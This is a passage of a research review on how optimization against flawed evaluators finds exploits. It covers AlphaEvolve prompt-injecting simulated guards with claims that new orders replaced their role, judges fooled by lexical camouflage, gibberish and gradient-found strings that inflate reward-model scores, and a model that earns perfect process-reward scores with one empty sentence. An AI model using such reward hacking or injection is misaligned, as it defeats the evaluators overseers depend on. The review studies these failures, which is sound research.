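| Asked how the guard would answer another question | $83 |
| Reworded the same question | $93 |
| Added a request to pay attention and more context | $94 |
| Presented the question as a check of the facts | $96 |
| Told the guard to answer as the truthful guard would | $98 |
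| Claimed that a fault required the guard to be truthful | $103 |
| Claimed that new orders had replaced the guard's role | $110 |

The smallest steps could be luck, since a single trial that goes from $0 to $110 raises the average by about $3. The whole rise would take almost nine such trials, so it is harder to explain by luck.

The search found the intended solution before it found manipulation. The exploit could beat that solution only because the guards' mistakes made a perfect strategy look $27 worse than it was. With reliable guards, the perfect strategy would have earned the maximum, and manipulation could at best have tied it. An evaluator can therefore lead a search to exploits by underrating good solutions as well as by overrating bad ones.

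AlphaEvolve's language model also left notes on what it was doing, which random mutation cannot do. It wrote that the problem was the guards' understanding of the questions, not the logic. After honest rewording failed, it proposed *prompt injection*, inserting text that overrides a model's instructions. "We attack the framework of the simulation itself," it wrote, and the questions that followed did so. A model's notes may not fully explain why it made a change, but these are much stronger evidence of a deliberate exploit than anything in the case of the missing slice.

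The experiment supports both the argument from knowledge and the argument from selection. People have written a lot about prompt injection, so the model could draw on a known technique, and the search favored whichever wording earned the most. The model tried manipulation only after feedback showed that its honest attempts had fallen short, which fits the earlier point that feedback can make an initially unlikely exploit much more likely.

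Both games were artificial and used very cheap models. A better model might have understood the correct strategy and resisted the manipulation. Georgiev and colleagues do not report how many runs ended in an exploit, so the exploit rate is unknown.

### Borrowed vocabulary

*Prompt optimization* is a search over a model's instructions, like the loop that Hu and Tang tested. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of using such searches in commercial work, mostly on systems that review contracts and check whether they comply with company policy.

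In one case, a system had to identify clauses that broke a policy and explain why. A judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers and gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The search changed the system's instructions so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of those terms. The share of explanations the judge passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system became no more precise at identifying the clauses.

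Wahi calls the improvement "entirely lexical camouflage", which may go too far. The same paper describes a judge that rejected a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. If that happened often, some of the increase came from good explanations that the judge had wrongly rejected before. The unchanged precision does not rule this out, because precision measures which defects the system found, not how well it explained them. Human reviewers could settle the question by grading the explanations from before and after the change.

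The size of the increase is also uncertain. Wahi ran each measurement once, used models from a single family, and had fewer than 20 cases in most of the test sets. With fewer than 20 cases, 23.1 percent must be 3 out of 13, but 80.0 percent of 13 is not a whole number, so the two figures may not cover the same cases. Wahi's later paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, repeats the figures as evidence of exploitation but says they do not come from a controlled experiment.

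Even so, the exploit probably took few attempts to find, since Wahi's searches usually lasted about five rounds. People also repeat an examiner's favorite terms, so a pretrained prior offers little protection against this exploit.

Another of Wahi's searches exploited a flaw in the code around the judge rather than persuading the judge. The search was rewriting the instructions for a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing usable scores, and the surrounding code silently filled in a 3 each time. Because 3 was close to the typical reference score, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the search chose the broken instructions as the best. Like GenProg's exploits of faulty test scripts, this one needed no understanding of the evaluator.

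### Revising text to satisfy a judge

A judge can also write comments for a model to use in its next draft. In best-of-n and beam search, the judge affects only which outputs are kept, but its comments change what the model writes, as *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) points out. The limit on how much best-of-n can raise an exploit's probability therefore does not apply to repeated revision.

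In an early experiment, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) had a language model revise 23 college application essays over five rounds. The same model, with a different prompt, judged the essays, giving scores and comments. Human annotators scored them using the same grading guide. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. With GPT-4, the judge still scored the essays too high, but the human scores of the later drafts improved.

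It seems more likely that access to the revision history inflated the judge's scores than that the model learned to write essays that exploit the judge. Pan and colleagues also gave each essay to a fresh copy of the judge without the earlier drafts or comments, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. If the essays had contained a trick that worked on the judge, the fresh copy should have given inflated scores too. The gap between the original judge's scores and the human ones also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge were given different amounts of the history. Each new draft replaced the last one whatever its score, so the loop did not select drafts.

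A newer experiment, in Kim's *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), separates the effects of revision and judging more clearly. A model converted pictures of tables into code and revised each result seven times using a judge's comments. Kim scored the results against the correct tables on a scale from 0 to 1. Average accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.772 on 476 financial tables and hardly changed on 272 tables from other documents.

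Kim repeated the process with a general request for improvement in place of the judge's comments. Accuracy fell by the same amount on the 99 tables that both versions completed, so the comments were not the main cause of the decline. Repeatedly asking a model to improve its work can damage parts that were already correct. This decline was therefore not evidence that the search had exploited the judge.

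### Choosing among several answers

Best-of-n provides a cleaner test, because the model writes every answer before the judge sees any of them. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judge them itself. Hidden unit tests determined which programs were correct. With one program per problem, 27 percent of the programs were correct, and the judge accepted about 47 percent. When the judge chose one program from 16, only 29 percent of its choices were correct, but it accepted about 88 percent.

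Scoring error alone could produce this result. Suppose a judge accepts 45 percent of wrong programs, about the rate Zhou measured for this model, and makes each mistake independently. The chance that it rejects all of 16 wrong programs is less than one in 10,000, so it will almost always accept at least one, even on a problem the model cannot solve.

But the judges' mistakes were not independent. Zhou gave wrong programs to three judges from two model families, and all three accepted about 16 percent of them, more than twice the rate that independent mistakes would produce. These programs may share a misleading style, or they may just contain bugs that are hard to spot. Zhou describes them as clean in structure but did not isolate a feature that would make other wrong programs pass. As with learned reward models, selection clearly found the judge's mistakes, but it is less clear that selection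 found a method that would work again.

A judge can also be too imprecise to guide a search well. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) studied best-of-4 selection on 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, and the judge scored two-thirds of the pairs of answers as ties. Selection achieved only 21 percent of the improvement that a perfect judge would have. A search that chooses at random among tied answers misses good ones, but it also does little to favor answers that exploit the judge.

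Other judges have guided searches successfully. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), two judges chose among up to 40 answers to open-ended questions. The average improvement over a single answer grew from 7.8 points with 4 answers to 17.2 with 40. A separate, larger language model graded the chosen answers, so the gain did not come simply from the judges scoring their own choices highly. Unlike Zhou's unit tests, though, the grader could have shared some of the judges' biases, such as a bias toward confident prose.

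There is less evidence on evolutionary search with a judge. In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) split each task into specific requirements, such as whether a chart has a title, and had a judge mark whether each was met. On a software development benchmark, their method met 61.9 percent of requirements, compared with 39.9 percent for the best existing system they tested. But the search kept only four candidates at a time and ran for three rounds, so it had little opportunity to find rare exploits. On two of the four benchmarks, the judge that guided the search also produced the final scores, which would hide any exploit that fooled it.

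### Making judges harder to exploit

Splitting a task into specific questions reduces how much a confident tone can affect the score, provided the questions cover what people want. Comparing answers directly can also help. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, Landesberg found that asking the judge which was better raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21 to 61 percent. Direct comparison makes a judge better at ranking ordinary answers, but Landesberg's figures do not show whether it makes the judge harder to manipulate.

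Giving a judge more detailed instructions may help less than people expect. Wahi rewrote a judge's scoring guide four times, but the judge never matched more than 25 of 54 reference scores, the same number it matched with the original guide. When the judge explained its reasoning before giving a score, it matched 28. That is a small improvement from a single run, and a language model produced most of the reference scores.

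In a stronger change, Zhou made the judge write its own solution before evaluating the candidate. A judge that has already settled on an answer should be less likely to accept a plausible wrong one. When an 8-billion-parameter judge chose among 16 programs, the gap between the share it accepted and the share that were correct fell from 38 to 23 percentage points. With the original 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method therefore works best on problems the judge can already solve.

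## Gradient-based token search as the contrast case

In best-of-n, beam search and evolutionary program search, a language model writes the candidates, so the results depend on both the model's prior and the evaluator's flaws. *Gradient-based token search* removes the prior. It uses the evaluator's gradients to decide which tokens to change, and it allows any string, however unlikely as text. If it finds high-scoring strings that best-of-n never returns, the prior probably kept best-of-n from finding them.

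Researchers developed many of these methods to find text that gets around a model's safety training. Other researchers use them to study reward models or to learn what parts of a language model respond to.

### How gradients guide the choice of tokens

A search for a one-token answer can try every token. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. One model's highest-scoring tokens were sensible, with "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder" near the top. Its lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence, but also included "pathologist". That model's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, which form about 66 billion pairs, so a search for longer strings needs some guidance about which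 ones to try.

A *gradient* provides it. A neural network represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and calculates the score from those numbers. Working backward from the score shows how much it would change if each number changed very slightly. Suppose a position holds token a, with embedding e(a), and g is the gradient at that position. The estimated effect of replacing a with token b is:

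(e(b) − e(a)) · g

A single backward pass gives this estimate for every token at every position. The search then tries some of the most promising replacements, computes the actual scores of the resulting strings, keeps the best and repeats. This method requires access to the evaluator's weights, whereas best-of-n needs only its scores.

The gradient estimate is reliable only for tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large change because there are no tokens halfway between "dog" and "cat". A search can instead adjust the embeddings freely and round each one to the nearest real token at the end, but Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) point out in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that rounding can lose most of the gain.

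In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured how noisy the estimates are. They searched for text that strongly activates particular features of a small language model, meaning directions in its internal activity that respond to certain kinds of text. Of the replacements they tried, those with the best estimates were hardly more likely to help than lower-ranked ones, but they produced a disproportionate share of the largest gains.

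Changing one token at a time also leaves a search stuck when an improvement requires two changes at once. For example, if a word consists of two tokens, replacing either one alone may produce nonsense with a lower score. Random mutation had the same difficulty when a program had several bugs, while a language model could fix them all in a single edit. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) therefore had a language model periodically rewrite the strings that gradient search had found. This gave better combinations of fluency and effect than gradient search alone.

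Gradient-based token search often produces unreadable strings because almost all strings are unreadable. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁶ strings of 12 tokens. Thompson and colleagues' measurements of ordinary text imply that a typical 12-token passage has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹, so there are roughly 10¹⁹ such passages, or one string in 10³⁷. Unless the score favors readable text, nothing keeps the search among these passages.

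### How unlikely the winning strings are

Kwa and colleagues ran a gradient search against Starling 7B-alpha, the reward model they had also tested with ordinary samples. The search revised 133-token strings over 1,000 rounds. Under Llama 7B-chat, the best string had a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰, or one in 10⁵⁸², which averages 10.1 nats per token. If all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, the average would be 10.4.

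The string's score was also unimpressive. If a model wrote it 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaved normally, the model's KL divergence from the original would be 13.35 nats, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03. By the best-of-n formula, taking the best of about 1.7 million samples gives the same divergence, and if scores follow a bell curve, that sample would score about five standard deviations above average. For this reward model, searching without a prior therefore moved much further from normal text and gained much less.

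Kwa and colleagues warned that a stronger search might find higher scores, and a stronger search has since found them with a different reward model. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) targeted a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. They used reinforcement learning instead of gradients from the reward model. A language model wrote responses, and a fixed shuffle replaced each token with another before the text reached the reward model. The shuffle turned fluent writing into gibberish, so a preference for natural language no longer helped.

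Before training, the shuffled responses had an average score of −18. After training, they averaged 44, compared with 17 for answers written by GPT-5, and all 800 test responses outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Randomly generated strings averaged −3, and none outscored the GPT-5 answer. The reward model therefore greatly overrated certain patterns that random sampling is very unlikely to produce, rather than gibberish in general.

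In a version with a different token mapping, the high scores also depended on length. The first 1,792 tokens of the responses scored about 7 on average, but the full 2,048 scored above 30. A tree search that scored unfinished text would have had little basis for keeping those responses. Training could still find them because it scored complete responses and changed the model's weights to favor the better ones.

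### What a fluency penalty costs

A gradient search can be made to prefer readable text by adding a *fluency penalty*, which restores some of the language prior. If f(t) is the original score of a text t with n tokens, and p(t) is its probability under a language model, the search maximizes:

f(t) + (λ/n) · ln p(t)

When λ is zero, the search optimizes only the score, and a larger λ puts more weight on natural text. Comparing the best scores at different values of λ shows how much of the unrestricted search's success depended on unnatural strings.

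Thompson and colleagues ran such searches on the language model Pythia-12B. In one test, they searched for a 12-token prompt that would make the model continue with a chosen word but didn't contain that word. They measured fluency by *perplexity*. A perplexity of 40 means that the model gave each token a typical probability of 1 in 40. That is about average for a 12-token passage of real text, and 121 is one standard deviation above average. The table gives the best prompt with a perplexity below 130 and the best prompt overall. It expresses each score as how many times likelier the chosen word was than any other.

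| Chosen word | Best fairly natural prompt | Best prompt overall |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 3 times likelier (perplexity 94) | 101 times likelier (perplexity 18,840) |
| AI | 17 times likelier (perplexity 128) | 94 times likelier (perplexity 10,989) |
| grand | 32 times likelier (perplexity 115) | 130 times likelier (perplexity 1,481) |

The performance lost by using a fluent prompt varied considerably. A natural prompt did about a quarter as well as the best string for "grand", but only about 3 percent as well for "dog". The best string for "dog" was also more than 10²⁷ times less likely than the natural prompt. No realistic number of samples would be enough to find it, although many other strings might have worked just as well.

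Thompson and colleagues then compared gradient search with a scan of 100 million tokens of real text. They chose 350 random directions in the model's internal activity and looked for the text that best matched each one. Gradient search scored higher when perplexity was unlimited, but almost all of that advantage came from unnatural text. When they counted only reasonably natural strings, the scan did slightly better. Gradient search was still more efficient, since a standard run tried only about 77,000 strings.

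This supports the view that a language prior rules out many of the highest scores, but the evidence is indirect because a random direction is not an evaluator. There was also an exception. For one part of the model that responded to phrases such as "for example", gradient search found fairly natural prompts that activated it more strongly than any in a large sample of real text. Some of the best prompts combined several versions of the phrase, such as "ie example, if".

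A different experiment found a smaller drawback. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took 100 ordinary prompts and generated 100 responses to each with Vicuna-7B. They then searched for a different prompt that would make the same responses as likely as possible. The prompts they found were mostly garbled but often worked better than a sensible paraphrase. When GPT-4 guessed the prompt behind each set of responses, gradient search starting from that guess found a closer match in 92 percent of cases.

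A fluency penalty made the match worse. The unpenalized search matched better on 70 percent of the prompts, but the penalized search still beat GPT-4's guesses on 81 percent. Banning about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens, leaving only those that appeared in a collection of English text, did not clearly worsen the match. The strange characters were therefore not essential, and odd combinations of English word fragments worked about as well. The apparent nonsense did matter, because replacing single tokens changed the effect of garbled prompts more than that of natural ones.

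Many of the garbled prompts also worked on other models. GPT-4 graded Gemini Pro's answers to 75 of the 100 as fully faithful. If flaws in evaluators transfer in the same way, a second evaluator may not detect that a string exploited the first.

In Cardoso and colleagues' tests, a fluency penalty made the search less successful. Three people rated how well each string conveyed what the feature responded to, and the penalty made no significant difference to their ratings. The strings with the highest activation were usually understandable without it.

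Language models can also supply good candidates that gradient search misses. Cardoso and colleagues compared gradient search with beam search, which extended strings using the model's own predictions. Across 486 features, gradient search got the higher activation on 56 percent and beam search on 44 percent. A method combining the two beat gradient search alone on 70 percent. A prior therefore limits which strings a search considers, but it can also help the search find good ones among them. This is consistent with the argument that language models' knowledge makes some exploits easier to find.

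### Three process reward models under attack

*Reward Under Attack* is the most direct comparison of searches with and without a language prior, because it used both against some of the same graders. The researchers studied three process reward models for mathematics. The two Skywork models (1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters) estimate at each step how likely a solution is to succeed, and the last estimate is the solution's score. The Qwen model (7 billion parameters) is meant to detect the first wrong step, so a solution's score is its lowest step score.

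The researchers first edited questions and solutions without any search and scored the results with the two larger graders. Rephrasing a solution or changing its length lowered the average score by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a false assumption lowered it by 0.78 with Qwen but only 0.15 with Skywork. Changing the numbers in the question but not in the solution lowered it by 0.85 with Qwen and 0.45 with Skywork, and substituting an unrelated question lowered it by 0.32 and 0.20. Deleting the question lowered it by 0.20 with Skywork but only 0.07 with Qwen, far less than Qwen's 0.85 drop when the numbers conflicted.

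They then used gradients to find a string that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Each position in the string began as a mixture of possible tokens, and a growing penalty on mixtures gradually forced it to become a single token. The researchers optimized one string for eight solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and tested it on eight solutions to 2025 problems. They placed the string after the solution for Skywork, and between the question and the solution for Qwen.

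Separately, they used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to get high scores from the smaller Skywork grader or from Qwen. The table compares the results, with scores before and after adding a 100-token string.

| Grader | String added to 2024 solutions | Same string added to 2025 solutions | Model trained on the grader's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.24 to 0.95 | 0.31 to 0.92 | Score above 0.8, accuracy at most about 4% |
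| Skywork 7B | 0.29 to 0.35 | 0.32 to 0.38 | Not tested |
| Qwen 7B | 0.66 to 0.44 | 0.29 to 0.25 | Score of 1.0, accuracy 0% |

Gradient search easily fooled the smaller Skywork model, hardly affected the larger one, and appeared not to affect Qwen at all. Yet the model trained against Qwen reached a perfect score within 100 training steps by answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so a grader that penalizes only wrong steps would not mark it down.

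The token search used very few solutions and a single random seed. Groups this small can differ widely. Before any string was added, Qwen's average score for flawed solutions was 0.66 on the first eight and 0.29 on the second eight. Qwen's apparent resistance may also partly reflect a weak search. With the best string the search found for Qwen, solutions scored well below those with no string, so the result provides little evidence about whether a better string exists.

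Taking the lowest step score probably helped Qwen, as it helped against Shihab and Afrin's padding, but it did not protect against a response with no mathematical steps.

### How much of the gain was style

The model trained against the smaller Skywork grader wrote elaborate solutions that were nearly always wrong. To estimate how much of its higher score came from style, the researchers had its solutions to 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the original model, 0.641 for the trained model and 0.472 for the trained model's solutions after rephrasing. The share of the gain that disappeared was:

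(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%

Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average, so a drop of 0.169 suggests that training had produced wording that this grader scored especially highly. The estimate is valid only if rephrasing removed nothing but style. The remaining 57 percent does not reflect better reasoning either, because accuracy stayed near zero. Some of it may have come from mathematical content that looked sophisticated but was wrong.

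The 43 percent figure applies only to the smaller Skywork grader. The researchers conclude that current process reward models detect fluency rather than correct reasoning, but this conclusion fits Skywork better than Qwen. Qwen strongly penalized many false assumptions, and its main weakness was that it did not require that a solution make progress.

Neither result shows how often inference-time search would find these exploits, because training can make a rare response common over many steps. The researchers did not measure how often the original model stopped after one empty sentence. Since reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes, the model must have written something similar, or responses leading toward it, during training. Snell and colleagues' beam search also returned some solutions only one or two steps long. Requiring a final answer would block the one-sentence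 exploit, but not an elaborate wrong solution.

### Gibberish and fluent exploits

A failed gradient search is poor evidence that a grader is safe. When Qwen was the grader, the search failed to raise scores with a 100-token string, but a short English sentence received a perfect score. A developer who tested only for unusual strings would have missed the exploit that mattered most for a model writing ordinary text.

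A successful gradient search does not prove that ordinary search is dangerous. Zhang and colleagues found gibberish that got high scores from a reward model, but the same model had the best results on a benchmark of more ordinary responses. A language model sampling at normal settings would hardly ever write that gibberish, so best-of-n could use the reward model without encountering this flaw, though it might encounter others.

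Gibberish and natural text may also exploit different parts of an evaluator. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) describes earlier research in which a language model's layers often processed garbled prompts along different paths than natural text that had similar effects. If reward models behave similarly, training one to reject gibberish might do little to stop it from overrating a confident wrong answer.

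The boundary between the two kinds of exploit is blurred, however. In *Reward Under Attack*, the strings that fooled the smaller Skywork model consisted largely of mathematical connectives, such as "Therefore" and "Thus", and formatting. A solution could plausibly contain too many connectives, even though any particular sequence of 100 is extremely unlikely. The researchers also found that high scores persisted over a wider range of small changes to the optimized string than to a random one, which makes it more plausible that other versions would work. Adding natural-sounding connectives to wrong solutions would test whether the exploit works in ordinary prose.

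Gradient search can also exploit word meanings that people understand. In one of Graham and colleagues' tests, a story described a politician's healthcare plan, and the search could rewrite one sentence to make a model call the plan "rash" instead of "sound". The intended solution was to make the plan seem reckless, but the search used the medical meaning of "rash" and produced an ungrammatical sentence about shingles, fever and headache. A person could have thought of the same trick and written it fluently.

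Newer methods combine gradients with a language prior during inference. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses a diffusion language model, which starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds. Gradients from a reward model influence which tokens fill the blanks in each round. Methods of this kind outperformed best-of-n on all the benchmarks tested. Because the gradients change the token probabilities during generation, the n-fold limit does not apply, and such a search could find fluent exploits that best-of-n would need many more samples to find.

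## Where language-model search did not find the flaw

Many searches with language models return no exploit. That supports the idea of a protective prior only if the model hardly ever writes the exploit. Three other explanations are possible, and each has its own check:

| Why the search returned no exploit | How to check |
|---|---|
| The model almost never writes the exploit | Sample the model many times without selection |
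| The exploit scores no higher than intended solutions | Write the exploit by hand and score it |
| The budget was small | Run the search for longer, or many more times |
| The evaluator was sound | Confirm that it rejects known kinds of exploit |

Rarity and budget are hard to separate, because a prior protects a search only if it makes the exploit rare compared with the budget.

### A known exploit that search missed

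Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, tested a score whose flaw they had identified in advance. A language model designed machine-learning pipelines for six datasets, choosing the input features, the type of model and its settings. It also explained each design with a list of claims, such as that a certain feature was important. To check a claim, the evaluator contradicted it, for example by removing the feature and retraining, and measured how far accuracy fell. In its simplest form, the score for an explanation with n claims was:

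explanation score = (1/n) · Σ max(0, Q − Qᵢ)

Here Q is the pipeline's accuracy and Qᵢ is its accuracy after the evaluator contradicts claim i. Because the score is an average, leaving out weak claims raises it. Suppose an explanation makes ten claims, and contradicting any one of four of them lowers accuracy by 5 points, while contradicting any of the other six has no effect. That explanation scores 2 points. An explanation that makes only one of the four strong claims scores 5 points, though it gives the reader much less information.

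The search maximized Q plus λ times the explanation score. To find out whether the second part was large enough to influence the search, Lee and colleagues defined a *pressure ratio*:

ρ = (average of λ · explanation score) / (standard deviation of Q)

When ρ is far below 1, differences in accuracy almost entirely determine which pipeline wins, so the absence of exploits is uninformative. In the team's usual setup, ρ was only 0.007 to 0.089. They then raised λ until ρ reached 41.7 on one dataset and 63.7 on another. At the highest setting, the explanation score changed which pipeline won in 72 percent of runs, sometimes lowering the winner's accuracy by 19 percentage points.

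The explanations still did not get shorter in the 180 runs of the main experiments. On a credit-scoring dataset, the average number of claims stayed between 10.6 and 12.2 at every setting. Another 90 runs with a different selection rule and about twice as many proposals gave the same result. But when the prompt explained the averaging rule and asked for fewer claims, the model made 18 to 35 percent fewer on four of the six datasets, so it was able to write shorter lists.

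Lee and colleagues call the null result "largely structural", because their setup gave the search little chance to find the exploit. The feedback included scores but not the number of claims, and no run had more than 38 proposals. The evaluator also departed from the simple average when an explanation named three or more important features. It then removed some of them together and counted a single result, so dropping a claim might not change the score.

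They averaged the number of claims over every proposal in a run, which could also have hidden an effect, because the average would hardly change if the search picked a proposal with a short list as its winner. The experiment gives little support to the idea that the language model's prior protects against exploits. A list that is a third shorter is not especially improbable text, and the small budget, the missing feedback and the grouped scoring could each explain why search did not favor it.

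In a separate test, the model could check up to four features per proposal before submitting its explanation. On the credit-scoring dataset, the share of tested claims that passed rose from 40 to 50 percent, but the explanation score on held-out data fell from 0.034 to 0.016. The model seems to have selected claims that would pass, although special scoring rules for small pipelines may have caused part of the drop.

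### Exploits among hundreds of winning programs

The older collections of anecdotes could not show how often searches ended in an exploit. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) counted this for five tasks in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each on every task, with 200 proposals per run and GPT-5 mini writing the programs. They then checked whether the best program from each run performed its task.

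| Task | What the evaluator wrongly accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling 300 transactions | A schedule with only 3 of them | 3 of 120 |
| Sending data between cloud providers | A plan that sent nothing | 2 of 113 |
| Sending data between cloud providers | A plan that misreported its price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving requests to language models | A server that answered 2 percent of requests | 22 of 120 |
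| Packing circles in a square | Nothing found | 0 of 120 |
| Spreading points in a triangle | Nothing found | 0 of 120 |

The 240 runs on the last two tasks produced no exploits, but they are not evidence about the prior, because the evaluators for those tasks checked that every answer was valid. Where the evaluator had a flaw, the same model and methods exploited it in 2 to 18 percent of runs.

The scheduling exploit was rare, at 3 runs in 120. That would correspond to about one program in 8,000 if each new program had the same independent chance of containing the exploit and it always won. A single run was fairly safe, but people who use these methods often keep the best result from several runs. At that rate, 40 runs have a 64 percent chance of including the exploit at least once. The exploit scored about five times as high as the best independent samples, so it would win whenever it appeared.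 It also spread within a run, and in the worst case the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it.

None of the 118 winning programs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash used the scheduling exploit. All three cases came from GPT-5 mini's runs. The evaluator had the same flaw for both models, so a difference in their priors is a natural explanation, but three cases are too few to establish it. If both models were equally prone to the exploit, there would be about a one in eight chance of all three cases coming from GPT-5 mini's runs. Three of Gemini's winning programs did misreport prices on the cloud task.

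Most researchers would miss exploits this rare. According to *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), they usually run an evolutionary method once, and sometimes up to three times. If an exploit wins 2.5 percent of runs, there is about a 93 percent chance that three runs would miss it.

### How much evolution adds to sampling

In principle, putting winning programs back into the prompt can take a search far beyond what the model would write from the original request. Oved and colleagues measured how much this improved scores. One evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens as one independent sample, mainly because its prompt contained earlier programs, so they gave both methods the same number of tokens. They also removed the exploits they had found. Evolution then beat sampling by 5 percent or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method, and by 23 to 28 percent in the other three,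 all on the triangle problem.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reports a similar result on nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an established evolutionary system, on four of them. A method that put randomly chosen working programs back into the prompt, without favoring high scorers, matched or beat it on six.

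These results suggest that evolutionary search often stays closer to the model's ordinary proposals than the worst-case mathematics allows. But similar scores do not prove that the programs were similar, since different programs can reach the same maximum score. The result also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's average advantage was 30 percent on the three systems tasks and 53 to 59 percent on the cloud task. In the main experiment, sampling had nearly stopped improving while evolution was still improving, so longer runs might have widened the gap.

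### How narrow model outputs are

More direct measurements show that models repeat themselves. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 outputs per prompt from versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. They estimated how many meaningfully different outputs each set contained, from 1 if all were the same to 16 if all were unrelated. The average fell from about 3.4 for the pretrained model to 1.8 after all its later training, and to 1.3 on school mathematics. Some of this narrowing is welcome, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also produces fewer different wrong answers.

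Sixteen samples show a model's common outputs but not its rare ones. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), Matthews and Hamilton had 16 models write about 70,000 poems each. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 percent of its poems, and the most common 1 percent of rhyming pairs made up 31 to 50 percent of all rhymes counted. Yet each model produced at least 9,800 different rhyming pairs.

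The number of samples strongly affects whether a search finds a rare output. The Qwen models used the nonexistent word "unrelentless" in 20 of roughly 350,000 poems, or about one in 18,000. At that rate, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 1.4 percent in 256 samples and about 97 percent in 60,000. Some of the poems' variety comes from their many different prompts, and a strange word is not an exploit. Still, a model can be very repetitive and also have many rare outputs that a large search would find.

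Using several models may widen a search, though perhaps not by much. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models often give similar answers to open-ended questions. But Matthews and Hamilton found some distinctive habits. The Gemma models, for example, used "plea" in 26 to 53 percent of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2 percent. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes got better results from AlphaEvolve by mixing in a cheaper model, possibly because it added variety.

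Search can also narrow the outputs further. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, tested 12 simple procedures that put earlier solutions back into the prompt. New candidates became more alike as a run continued, and varied less than candidates sampled in parallel from an unchanging prompt. This narrowing can fill the population with copies of an exploit found early, but if the search settles on an ordinary design first, it may miss both exploits and better designs.

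Rejecting candidates that were too similar usually increased variety but did not reliably improve the results. Sakarvadia and colleagues had more success by first sampling many candidates in parallel and starting the search from the best of them. This improved three established systems by 2 to 21 percent.

Low diversity is weak evidence of safety, because these diversity measurements compare the overall meaning of outputs, and an exploit can be a tiny edit. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, for example, four runs stayed within their starting family of designs, yet two of them found the missing-slice exploit.

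### Familiar answers and the effect of a hint

Tao saw AlphaEvolve readily propose bell curves, an example of the same narrowness. Georgiev and colleagues also saw it with a less famous function. The best function for one inequality is based on the hyperbolic secant, and AlphaEvolve guessed the correct form within two rounds in every version they tried.

When AlphaEvolve searched for a counterexample to Borcea's conjecture, a claim about the roots of polynomials, it proposed polynomials of a few familiar kinds. The researchers penalized anything similar, but the search still found no counterexample. The failure may have nothing to do with the prior, because the conjecture may be true.

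The Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality gives a clearer test because its best constant is known to be about 1.5675. AlphaEvolve had to construct sequences of numbers that came as close to this constant as possible. When it looked for a general pattern, it quickly reached 1.5 and then stopped improving. With hints from the literature, it reached about 1.533, using sequences that were essentially variations on the hints. Better sequences existed and the evaluator would have rewarded them, so only the model's proposals or the budget could have limited the search.

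A hint made a larger difference to AlphaEvolve's work on Nikodym sets. These sets are defined on a grid of q by q points, with lines given by the arithmetic of a finite number system. A Nikodym set is a collection of these points such that every point in the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the collection. The aim is to make the set as small as possible.

When q is a perfect square, mathematicians know how to leave out about q^(3/2) points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q, ignoring constant factors. For q = 10,201, q^(3/2) is about 1 percent of the grid, while q log q is about 0.09 percent. The researchers then reran the experiment, telling AlphaEvolve only that the better size was possible. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually matched the known result.

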